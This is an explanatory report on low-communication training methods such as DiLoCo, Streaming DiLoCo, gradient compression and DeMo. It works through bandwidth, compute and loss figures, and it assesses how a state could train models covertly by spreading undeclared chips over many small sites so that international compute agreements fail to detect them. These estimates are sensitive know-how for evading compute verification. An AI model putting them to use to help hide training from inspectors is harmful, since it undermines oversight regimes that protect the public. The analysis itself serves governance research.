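# Low-communication AI training across distant sites, and what it means for covert compute

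## Why training is usually done at one site

Low-communication training methods train one AI model on chips at several distant sites, sending far less data between them than the standard method requires. In DiLoCo, the best known of these methods, each site takes many training steps alone before the sites combine their results. Companies are interested because it is hard to find enough power and land for a very large data centre in one place. Governments are interested because several proposed international agreements would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and inspectors would enforce those limits largely by finding and monitoring chips. A state could cheat by spreading undeclared chips (covert compute) over many small buildings. What it could train with them depends on how much the slow links between the buildings hinder training.

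AI training usually happens at a single site, meaning one location whose chips share a fast internal network and connect to other locations only over slower links.

### One training step

A language model contains a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, with which it turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts those numbers in small steps. In each step the chips take a batch of text, run it through the model in a forward pass, and compare the model's probabilities with the tokens that really came next. The comparison yields a single number, the loss: the average, over the batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which has one entry for each parameter and gives the rate at which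 the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Last, an optimiser moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry.

Adam, a common optimiser, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, two extra numbers per parameter.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a training guide from the AI company Hugging Face, puts the usual batch size at 4 million to 60 million tokens. A big run repeats the training step hundreds of thousands of times.

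### How much arithmetic a model takes

The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Total training compute is a count of FLOP over the whole run, while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second; the two are easy to confuse. A rule of thumb that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain gives the total from the size of the model and of its training text:

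C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four on the backward pass. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for them N is the number in use.

The same budget of FLOP can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best split in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that the big models of the day had seen far too little text. Their fit to more than 400 trained models was

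L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term is loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. In practice, loss for a given amount of training compute is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained at this ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model that Hoffmann's group trained to test the idea. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Many developers now deliberately depart from this ratio. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which uses more training compute than necessary to reach the same loss but produces a small model that takes little compute to run.

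With D fixed at 20N, the rule for compute becomes C ≈ 120N². A model ten times larger therefore takes a hundred times the compute, and a budget of 10^24 FLOP suits a model of about 91 billion parameters.

Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would take about 47 years to train Chinchilla. A thousand would take 17 days if sharing the work caused no delays.

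### Sharing a step among many chips

Data-parallel training is the standard way to split the work of training across chips. Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, called a replica, and each replica processes a different part of the batch. After the backward pass, the replicas average their gradients and all apply the same average, so their weights stay identical. With M replicas and equal shares of the batch, the average (g₁ + … + g_M)/M is, apart from rounding, the gradient that a single machine would have computed on the whole batch. Splitting the work this way therefore doesn't reduce the model's quality, but at every step the replicas must exchange gradients that contain one number for each of the model's parameters.

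The exchange that leaves every replica holding the average gradient is called an all-reduce. One common version arranges the machines in a ring. With four machines, each cuts its gradient into quarters and passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that quarter and passes the sum along. After three rounds each machine holds one fully summed quarter, and three more rounds copy these quarters to every machine. With M machines, each sends 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the gradient, which is always less than twice its size. The delay, however, grows with the number of machines in the ring.

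Engineers schedule much of this traffic to run while the chips are computing. The backward pass starts with the model's last layer, so the gradient for that layer can be sent while the chips work on earlier ones. According to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, this overlap begins to fail at around 512 chips, when a signal takes too long to go round the ring before the computation ends.

A second kind of traffic arises because large models do not fit on one chip. Weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages together take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each replica needs at least 14 chips, before counting any intermediate results. Developers can split individual matrix multiplications across chips (tensor parallelism) or place different layers on different machines (pipeline parallelism). They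 can also store a slice of the weights on each chip and have it fetch the rest just before use. All of these methods add communication within a training step, often many times, so the chips that make up one replica normally sit within metres of each other.

All this traffic can lower utilisation, the share of time that chips spend computing rather than waiting for data. A link slow enough to halve utilisation has the same effect as removing half the chips. The usual measure of utilisation divides the number of operations that the forward and backward passes need by the number that the chips could have done at full speed in the same time. This figure also includes losses unrelated to the network, so it is well below 100% even in a good data centre. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a range of 17% to 55% for the training runs in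 the group's database of notable models.

### What a slow link does

DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good worked example. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) asks how long its training would take if the participants used plain data parallelism over home internet connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For every update a participant has to send a 32-bit number for each parameter and receive one back:

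2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days.

At 8 days each, 235,000 updates would take roughly 5,000 years. None of that time is spent computing, so faster chips would not shorten it. To finish in 100 days, each update would have to take about 37 seconds, including computation.

It is tempting to blame the size of the model, but size mostly cancels out. Let B be the number of tokens in a batch, F the combined working speed of all the chips in the project, b the number of bits per gradient entry and W the speed of each participant's link. Computing one step takes 6NB/F seconds and exchanging the gradient takes about 2Nb/W. The ratio of exchange to computing is then

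bF / 3BW,

and N has dropped out. What counts is the total computing power of the project, set against the batch size and the speed of the link. Take 16-bit gradients, a batch of 60 million tokens and H100s working at 40% of their top speed. Over 60 Mbps links, exchanging takes as long as computing once the whole project has the power of about two H100s. Over 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), a good business connection, the same point comes at about 280. Beyond it the chips stand idle for most of the time, unless some of the exchange can run in the background. Mixtures of experts fare worse, because every parameter has to travel while only a fraction of them contribute arithmetic for each token.

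Another remedy that follows from the ratio is to use bigger batches and so exchange gradients less often, but this works only up to a point. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the "critical batch size" the extra accuracy helps very little, and most of the additional text is wasted. Epoch AI assumes that this critical size grows only with about the square root of the amount of training text. The two other options are to let the replicas' weights diverge for a while between exchanges or to send a compressed gradient. Both change the mathematics of training, so the result is no longer guaranteed to match what a single site would have produced.

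### The link between sites, and who owns them

The links between distant sites vary widely. Two campuses of one company may be connected by a private cable with more capacity than a transatlantic one, while two basements may be connected over the public internet. The table repeats the DeepSeek-V3 calculation for three kinds of link, again with 32-bit gradients.

| Link between sites | Example speed | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
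|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated fibre between large data centres | 6 million Gbps | 0.03 seconds | 2 hours |
| Ordinary long-distance link between clusters | 10 Gbps | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| Consumer-grade internet between small sites | 0.06 Gbps | 8 days | 5,000 years |

The fibre figure comes from a scenario in which Epoch AI spread a training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants with spare capacity. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in all and train a model of 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times the size of DeepSeek-V3. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients so that the run would take at most 5% longer. Light would cross the network's 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradient in the remaining time would require a capacity of 6 million Gbps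 on each link, thirty times that of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Distance is therefore a small obstacle to the standard method. An owner who can pay for enough capacity can still average gradients at every step across half a continent, and Google has already split training runs between neighbouring data centres in this way.

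Epoch AI estimates that over an ordinary long-distance link of 10 Gbps with a delay of 100 milliseconds, only a model of up to 560 million parameters could exchange its gradients within a second. Inside a modern data centre, a single network port runs at 400 Gbps, forty times as fast, and a rack of 72 chips has 72 such ports. Consumer internet is more than a hundred times slower than the 10 Gbps link. Even with ten minutes for each exchange, it could handle a model of only about 600 million parameters.

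*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training across distant pools of chips under one coordinator, and "decentralised" for training on chips that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and Epoch AI calls both arrangements decentralised. The difference matters here because relying on independent contributors creates additional problems. They have to be persuaded to join, their machines vary in speed and drop out without notice, and each participant needs some way to check that strangers have done the work they report.

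A state that hides its own chips avoids most of these problems, because it can install the same hardware everywhere, staff the sites and give orders. But if the sites are small and use ordinary lines, their connections will be as weak as those in a volunteer network. Volunteer projects therefore give a fair idea of what a covert programme could do with limited bandwidth, but they are a poor guide to how many chips it could gather.

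### Why this matters for agreements on AI

As long as training needs fast links, a large training run needs one or a few large facilities, which are hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, based part of their case for regulating AI through its hardware on how detectable such facilities are, since tens of thousands of chips in one place draw tens of megawatts and fill a building that can cover several football fields. They conceded in a footnote that training spread over many data centres might undermine this argument. Later proposals rely on the same premise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and they consider the ban verifiable because frontier AI takes thousands of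 expensive, specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and found that six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption, both of which work best against large sites. Some authors treat dispersal as a threat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want inspectors to rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. How seriously to take that warning depends on how well a model trains when its replicas rarely exchange data.

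## DiLoCo: synchronising once every many steps

The idea of letting replicas train alone for a while and then averaging them predates large language models. In 2017 McMahan and colleagues proposed it for mobile phones, under the name federated averaging. Each phone trains a copy of a shared model on its owner's data, a server averages the copies, and the data never leave the phones. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analysed the same scheme purely as a way to save communication. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the simple update rule from the previous section to one random batch after another. In local SGD, each replica takes H such steps by itself, where H is the synchronisation interval, and then all replicas adopt the average of their weights. Stich proved that on convex (bowl-shaped) losses, local SGD makes as much progress per gradient as averaging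 at every step, while exchanging data up to about √T times less often over T steps, which is a factor of 500 for a run of 250,000 steps.

Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, though, and early trials of local SGD on them were discouraging. Ortiz and colleagues reported in 2021 that it struggled to train image classifiers on 16 or more replicas. Most researchers synchronised at least every 20 steps, which is too often for a slow link. Also in 2021, Reddi and colleagues published the framework that DiLoCo would later use. It treats the average change in the weights as a gradient and feeds it to a second optimiser, whereas federated averaging applies that average directly.

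### The algorithm

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind applied this framework to language models. Each replica takes its inner steps alone, using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The outer step updates the shared model using Nesterov momentum. With θ for the shared weights and θₘ for the weights of replica m, one round runs as follows.

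1. **Copy.** Every replica starts from the shared weights: θₘ ← θ.
2. **Inner steps.** Replica m draws a batch from its own share of the data, computes the gradient and takes an AdamW step. It does this H times without contacting the others.
3. **Pseudo-gradient.** Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. **Average.** The replicas average their pseudo-gradients over the slow links: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M.
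5. **Outer step.** A running sum v, which starts at zero, takes in the new average, v ← μv + Δ, and the shared weights move: θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv).
6. **Broadcast.** Every replica receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

The outer learning rate η was 0.7 and the momentum μ was 0.9. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step returns the average of the replicas' weights, which is federated averaging. If the replicas use an all-reduce in step 4, each one already has Δ and can compute the new θ locally, so step 6 adds no traffic. Each replica keeps its own Adam running averages. Sending them too would triple the traffic, and Douillard and colleagues found no significant benefit from it.

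This example uses two replicas of a model with a single weight w, and plain gradient steps in place of AdamW. Replica 1 has the loss (w − 8)²/2 and replica 2 has (w − 12)²/2, so the average loss is lowest at w = 10. Both start at w = 0, with an inner learning rate of 0.1 and H = 2. Each inner step moves a replica a tenth of the remaining distance to its own minimum, so replica 1 goes from 0 to 0.8 to 1.52, and replica 2 from 0 to 1.2 to 2.28. Their pseudo-gradients are −1.52 and −2.28, which average −1.90. Plain averaging would set w to 1.90, but the outer step sets it to 0.7 × (1.90 + 0.9 × 1.90) = 2.53.

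In the second round the average pseudo-gradient is only −1.42, but v still contains most of the earlier one, so w jumps to 5.49. Plain averaging would have reached 3.44. Two rounds later, momentum carries w past the target, to 10.9, before it swings back. This overshoot is unhelpful in an example with one weight and no noise. But a large model has many directions in which the slope is gentle and keeps the same sign from round to round, and momentum saves many rounds there.

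### What the outer momentum contributes

Douillard and colleagues also tried plain SGD and Adam as the outer optimiser. Both did poorly, and Adam was unstable. Step size explains part of the difference. If Δ stayed the same every round, v would grow to Δ/(1 − μ), or ten times Δ, and each outer step would move the shared weights seven times as far as plain averaging. In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) proved for convex losses that momentum does multiply the step size in this way. They showed that a large outer step can make up for an inner learning rate that is too small, but not for one that is too large. They also proved that Nesterov's scheme makes more progress per exchange. When gradients contain no noise, the remaining error shrinks as the inverse square of the number of rounds, rather than as the inverse.

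DiLoCo can run with a single replica (M = 1), which takes its inner steps and then applies an outer step to its own progress. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Meta and found a lower loss than with any larger number of replicas. In runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, ordinary AdamW needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute to match the single-replica run.

That result suggests that the headline comparisons can understate DiLoCo's compute penalty. When DiLoCo equals or beats data-parallel training, the data-parallel run usually lacks the outer momentum, which a single site could add with almost no overhead. A fair estimate of the penalty compares several replicas with one replica that has the same outer optimiser.

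### Why replicas drift apart

Long intervals between exchanges waste steps and also change where training settles, because each replica moves towards the minimum of its own loss. If replica 1's loss in the toy example is made three times as steep, 3(w − 8)²/2, the average loss is lowest at w = 9. With H = 1 training settles there, but with H = 10 it settles at about 9.6. With a very long interval each replica reaches its own minimum, and the average of 8 and 12 is 10, however steep either loss is.

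If all replicas draw on the same mixture of text, they share a minimum, and the drift comes from the luck of the batches. Khaled and colleagues quote the best known guarantee for local SGD on convex losses. Leaving out constant factors, the error after R rounds is at most

LD²/(RH) + σD/√(MRH) + (Lσ²D⁴)^(1/3) / (H^(1/3) R^(2/3)),

where L measures curvature, σ the noise in the gradients and D the distance from the starting point to the best weights. The first two terms depend only on the total number of inner steps, RH, and on M, and they are the same as for averaging at every step. The last term is the price of drift. With RH fixed, it grows as the cube root of H, so an interval a thousand times longer makes it ten times larger.

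Language models behave roughly as this suggests, except at very short intervals. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, trained a 134-million-parameter model on four replicas. DiLoCo's loss was 3.034 at H = 5, about 2.96 from H = 10 to H = 30, and 3.016 at H = 75. The loss is higher at H = 5 because each pseudo-gradient sums only a few batches and is noisy, and it rises again beyond H = 30 because of the drift. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that the loss rises more slowly with H in larger models, which makes it easier to train large models over slow links.

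### A gradient of nothing

The pseudo-gradient takes the place of a gradient in the outer step, but it is generally not the gradient of any function. *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning* (Charles and Rush, 2021) works out when it is. A list of slopes is the gradient of some function only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, meaning that the effect of weight j on slope i equals the effect of weight i on slope j. This holds for one gradient step. For two steps in a row, the matrix involves a product of two symmetric matrices, one for the curvature at the starting point and one for the curvature where the first step landed, and such a product is usually not symmetric. Losses with the same curvature everywhere are an exception, as are models with a single weight, and the toy example has both properties. AdamW takes the pseudo-gradient further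 from a true gradient because its steps also depend on earlier batches.

Gradient descent with small enough steps lowers the loss, but DiLoCo's outer steps are not guaranteed to steadily lower the loss or any other quantity. Charles and Rush constructed a case with two replicas and no randomness in which the shared weights move in a circle forever. This does not happen in the language-model runs described below, but it could still happen at other scales, so developers have to check again at each new one.

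### The 2023 experiment and its replication

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. For the main test, they trained the 150-million-parameter model normally for 24,000 steps, then made eight replicas and ran 128 rounds of H = 500 steps. To make the task harder, they sorted the text by similarity and gave each replica a different kind. The final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same compute reached 15.30 while exchanging data 500 times as often.

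The comparison favoured DiLoCo because the data-parallel run used batches eight times as large, about 4 million tokens each, which is a lot for so small a model. When a single replica used the same compute to take eight times as many steps with the smaller batch size, it reached a perplexity of 14.72. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that their method gets less out of each FLOP. The run was also far from typical. The replicas together processed about 1,800 tokens per parameter, some ninety times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and used roughly 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 4,000 times less than the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

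Within those bounds, the method was robust. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%. When each replica missed half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by 2.1%. This tolerance matters for later designs such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which do not wait for every site. Using more than eight replicas brought little further gain.

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the experiment at the company Prime Intellect and published their code. Training from scratch with eight replicas and H = 500, they reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data-parallel training. But DiLoCo trailed for most of the run and caught up only at the end, after 88,000 steps. In a run half as long, eight replicas did much worse than data-parallel training.

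Their larger test, with 1.1 billion parameters and four replicas, went less well. Data-parallel training reached 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with H = 125 and 11.14 with H = 500. Jaghouar and colleagues suspected that the batch size was responsible. The larger model used batches four times as big, so for the same H the replicas synchronised a quarter as often per token. An interval given in steps is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size. The conference abstract of *OpenDiLoCo* concluded that the method is "not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for data-parallel training, because it is less efficient over a small number of steps.

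Jaghouar and colleagues also trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model over real long-distance links. They placed one machine with eight H100s in Canada, one in Finland and one in each of two American states, with connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The machines computed for about 67.5 minutes, or 500 steps, and then spent 300 seconds averaging, so averaging took 6.9% of the time. Averaging after every step at that speed would have added about 42 hours of waiting to each 67.5 minutes of work. However, this setting, H = 500, had reduced quality the most in the earlier test.

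Later comparisons of DiLoCo with data-parallel training have had mixed results. Charles and colleagues measured a slightly lower loss for DiLoCo, 2.086 against 2.090, with two replicas, H = 30 and 10 billion parameters. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used eight replicas, a much longer interval of H = 500 and 215 million parameters, and measured a higher loss for DiLoCo, 2.802 against 2.723. The paper's own method measures how far the replicas drift and lengthens the interval when the drift allows. It reached a loss of 2.784 with 73 exchanges, against DiLoCo's 100. DiLoCo already cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of 500, so a further 27% cut hardly changes what a slow link can support.

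### Streaming DiLoCo

Synchronising every H steps divides the total traffic by H but leaves the bursts as large as before. At the end of each round, all the pseudo-gradients must cross the link at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) makes three changes to address this.

Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments of three layers and synchronises each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and 100 steps between synchronisations (H = 100), one would synchronise at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic is the same as when the whole model synchronises every 100 steps, but it is sent in smaller bursts. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so each burst is an eighth of the size.

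Douillard and colleagues also let the replicas keep computing during the transfer. A replica sends the pseudo-gradient of one fragment and takes a few more inner steps while it waits for the average. When the average arrives, the replica applies the outer step to the old shared weights, then sets the fragment halfway between the result and its own current weights. The update is slightly out of date when it is applied, but with a delay of up to ten inner steps the loss rose by less than 0.2%. They recommend a delay of at most five steps.

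Finally, they sent each value in four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so every value becomes plus or minus a power of two. The replicas use 32-bit arithmetic to add up what they receive. Sending only four bits per value did no measurable harm. Dropping some values did worse, although methods that add the omitted part to a later update do better, as the next section explains.

| Change | Total traffic | Peak traffic | Waiting time |
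|---|---|---|---|
| H inner steps between exchanges | divided by H | unchanged | divided by about H |
| One fragment at a time | unchanged | divided by the number of fragments | somewhat shorter |
| Computing during the transfer | unchanged | unchanged | none, if the transfer finishes in time |
| 4-bit values in place of 16-bit | divided by 4 | divided by 4 | shorter |

Douillard and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model of 100 billion parameters at 95% utilisation. Data-parallel training would need 391 gigabits per second (Gbps), and plain DiLoCo with H = 100 would need 49 Gbps. Synchronising in fragments reduces this to 11 Gbps, computing during the transfer reduces it further to 5.2 Gbps, and sending 4-bit values brings it down to 1.1 Gbps.

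The real training runs were smaller. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens across two replicas, reached a loss of 2.45 with both Streaming DiLoCo and data-parallel training. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes with Streaming DiLoCo and 4,418 terabytes with data-parallel training. With 4 billion parameters and a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the losses were 2.26 and 2.25. Two replicas are an easy case, because the loss grows as the same work is divided among more replicas.

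Every form of DiLoCo also takes more memory than data-parallel training, because each replica stores the old shared weights and the running sum v as well as its own weights and Adam's two averages. That makes five numbers per parameter instead of three. The streaming version can keep most of the extra numbers in a machine's ordinary memory and fetch them one fragment at a time.

### How fast a link the method needs

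Charles and colleagues used the same simulator to estimate the bandwidth that plain DiLoCo would need for three large models: a standard one with 10 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion, and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The table gives the link speed between sites, in Gbps, needed to reach a given utilisation.

| Synchronisation | 10B, 80% | 405B, 80% | 405B, 95% | 671B, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
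| Every step (data-parallel) | 184.2 | 222.3 | 323.8 | 569.0 |
| H = 10 | 49.4 | 72.0 | 184.2 | 152.6 |
| H = 50 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 59.6 | 33.9 |
| H = 100 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 33.9 | 16.0 |
| H = 300 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 6.2 |

For the 405-billion-parameter model at 80% utilisation, H = 100 lowers the required bandwidth from 222 Gbps to 7.5 Gbps. The reduction is 30-fold rather than 100-fold because data-parallel training can send most of its gradients during the backward pass, while plain DiLoCo pauses computation to communicate. Raising utilisation from 80% to 95% takes more than four times the bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3 needs the fastest links because it is a mixture of experts.

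These figures assume that one step of the 405-billion-parameter model takes 26 seconds. A site with half as many chips would take twice as long over each step and would need about half the bandwidth. In the previous section's notation, the ratio of exchange time to computing time falls from bF/3BW to bF/3BWH. With H = 100 and the same batch as in that section, exchanging takes as long as computing at about 28,000 H100s over 10 Gbps links, up from about 280. Over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, the number rises from about two H100s to about 170, and exchanging 4-bit values would raise that to nearly 700.

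DiLoCo puts a complete replica of the model at every site, so a faster link does not help a site that is too small to hold one. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter model fills the memory of at least 81 H100s, before counting DiLoCo's extra copies.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives, matters much less than bandwidth. Suppose that eight replicas form a ring with a delay of 100 milliseconds on each link. An all-reduce passes data along the ring 14 times, which adds 1.4 seconds. The simulated 10-billion-parameter model takes 0.8 seconds per step, so data-parallel training would spend most of its time waiting for messages even with unlimited bandwidth. With H = 100, the 1.4-second delay occurs once every 80 seconds of computing and takes up less than 2% of the time. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it occurs once every 43 minutes. Sites on different continents can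 therefore train almost as fast as sites in neighbouring towns, provided that their links have the same bandwidth.

LACCO, a November 2026 method from Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, further weakens the trade-off between bandwidth and utilisation. Streaming DiLoCo can overlap a transfer with about five inner steps before stale updates begin to hurt training, whereas LACCO overlaps it with the whole interval between synchronisations. Each replica alternates between training two sets of weights, sending the pseudo-gradient of one set while it trains the other. In a test with 500 million parameters, four replicas, H = 30 and links of 0.5 Gbps, plain DiLoCo spent almost half its time waiting, and LACCO finished each round 1.89 times as fast. The final losses were 2.557 for DiLoCo and 2.561 for LACCO.

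If the same held for the 405-billion-parameter model, the link would have to carry only one exchange per interval. With H = 100 and 16-bit values, that would take 2.5 to 5 Gbps, depending on the number of replicas, whereas plain DiLoCo needs 126.5 Gbps to reach 99% utilisation. But long intervals are still a problem. On the 134-million-parameter model with H = 75, LACCO's loss was 3.103, higher than DiLoCo's 3.016. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues did not test the intervals of hundreds of steps that the slowest links would require.

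## Sending less data at each synchronisation

Longer intervals make exchanges less frequent, but each exchange in plain DiLoCo still covers the whole model, even though most of the bits sent are unnecessary. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a pseudo-gradient in 32-bit numbers is 288 gigabytes (GB) and takes 38 minutes to send over a 1 Gbps line.

### Three ways to compress an update

Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, as Streaming DiLoCo does with its 4-bit values. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) uses two bits, which allow four possible values. The method divides the range of the numbers into four equal bins, replaces each number with the average of its bin, and sends the four averages along in a small table. A 512-million-parameter model trained this way reached a loss of 2.70, the same as with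 32 bits. With one bit, the loss was 4.79. Even one bit per number would reduce the data only 32-fold compared with 32 bits.

Sparsification sends some entries of the update and treats the rest as zero. In top-k sparsification, each replica sends the k entries furthest from zero, together with their positions. Choosing entries at random would avoid sending the positions, since all replicas could generate them from a shared seed, but it works much worse. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3% of the entries, the loss was 2.70 with top-k selection and 2.98 with random selection.

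Most weights sit in large matrices, so low-rank approximation can save a lot of data. It replaces a p × q matrix of updates with the product of a p × r matrix and an r × q matrix, which together hold r(p + q) numbers instead of pq. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and r = 32, that is 128 times fewer. If all replicas project onto the same r directions, averaging their compressed updates gives the same result as compressing their average, so an ordinary all-reduce still works (Hugging Face slides, 2025). In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024) tested PowerSGD, a low-rank method from 2019, at several values of the rank r on a 300-million-parameter model. Ranks below 16 did substantial damage, and even rank 32, which compressed the gradients about 26-fold, needed a thousand uncompressed steps at the start to avoid instability.

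### Error feedback

Dropping the small entries permanently would leave some weights almost untrained. Error feedback prevents this by having each replica store whatever it did not send and add it to the next update before choosing what to send.

Suppose a model has three weights, and a replica computes the update (6, −4, 3) every round but may send only one entry. Without error feedback, it sends the 6 every time, and the other two weights never change. With error feedback, the rounds go as follows.

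| Round | Stored remainder + new update | Sent | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, −4, 3) | 6, first weight | (0, −4, 3) |
| 2 | (6, −8, 6) | −8, second weight | (6, 0, 6) |
| 3 | (12, −4, 9) | 12, first weight | (0, −4, 9) |
| 4 | (6, −8, 12) | 12, third weight | (6, −8, 0) |

After four rounds the replica has sent (18, −8, 12) and still holds (6, −8, 0). These add up to (24, −16, 12), exactly four times the update, so nothing has been lost. But the correction to the third weight is delayed until round 4, even though the replica began to compute it in round 1, when the model was slightly different. Practical versions multiply the remainder by a factor β just below 1 in each round, so that very old corrections fade. With β = 0.95, half of a remainder is gone after about 14 rounds.

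### DisTrO and DeMo

DiLoCo's replicas exchange full updates infrequently, whereas those in Nous Research's DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet) exchange a very small update at every step. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, August 2024) announced the method without disclosing how it worked. The report describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens, using 32 H100s that each held a full replica. The data that each chip received per step fell from 74.4 GB to 86.8 megabytes (MB), a factor of 857, and the final loss was 2.373, against 2.449 for AdamW.

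The factor of 857 overstates the saving in downloads. A 16-bit gradient for this model takes up 2.4 GB, and the 74.4 GB baseline is exactly 31 of those, as if every chip had received a complete gradient from each of the others. In a ring all-reduce, each chip would receive only about 4.7 GB, which makes the saving about 54-fold. The saving in uploads was far larger if a server passed each chip's data on to the others, since each chip then sent only 2.8 MB per step. Neither saving reaches the reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude" promised in the abstract. Peng and colleagues also mentioned reductions of up to 3,000-fold in pre-training and 10,000-fold in fine-tuning, but gave no data for them. The run also did not use the consumer connections they had in mind. They estimated that a download would take 6.9 seconds at 100 Mbps. A step took about 2.9 seconds, so the chips would have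 been idle for about 70% of the time.

The *DeMo* paper (short for "decoupled momentum") followed about three months later. Nous describes DeMo as the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO" in a project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *DisTrO* page. DeMo may not be the exact method behind the August figures, because those came from a variant of AdamW and DeMo builds on plain gradient descent with momentum. In DeMo, each replica keeps its own running sum of gradients, m, and at every step does the following.

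1. **Accumulate.** It adds its own new gradient to the sum: m ← βm + g, with β = 0.999.
2. **Transform.** It cuts m into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and rewrites each block as a mixture of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG images also rely on.
3. **Select.** It picks the k strongest patterns in each block. Turned back into ordinary numbers, they form the update q.
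4. **Subtract.** It removes what it is about to send: m ← m − q.
5. **Exchange.** The replicas send one another the strengths and positions of their chosen patterns and average them into Q.
6. **Update.** Every weight moves by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in Q.

The subtraction is error feedback, with m as the stored remainder. All replicas apply the same Q, so their weights stay identical and only their momentum differs. In DiLoCo, the replicas share the outer momentum, but their weights diverge between exchanges.

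Peng and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the selected patterns are the fast-moving components of the momentum, which the replicas should share at once, while slower and noisier components can build up locally. But the algorithm selects patterns only by their strength, not by how fast they change. The patterns may not need to be waves, because a random set, redrawn at every step, did about as well. Sending raw entries without any transform did worse, plausibly because each pattern touches all the weights in its block, so even a few patterns update the model evenly.

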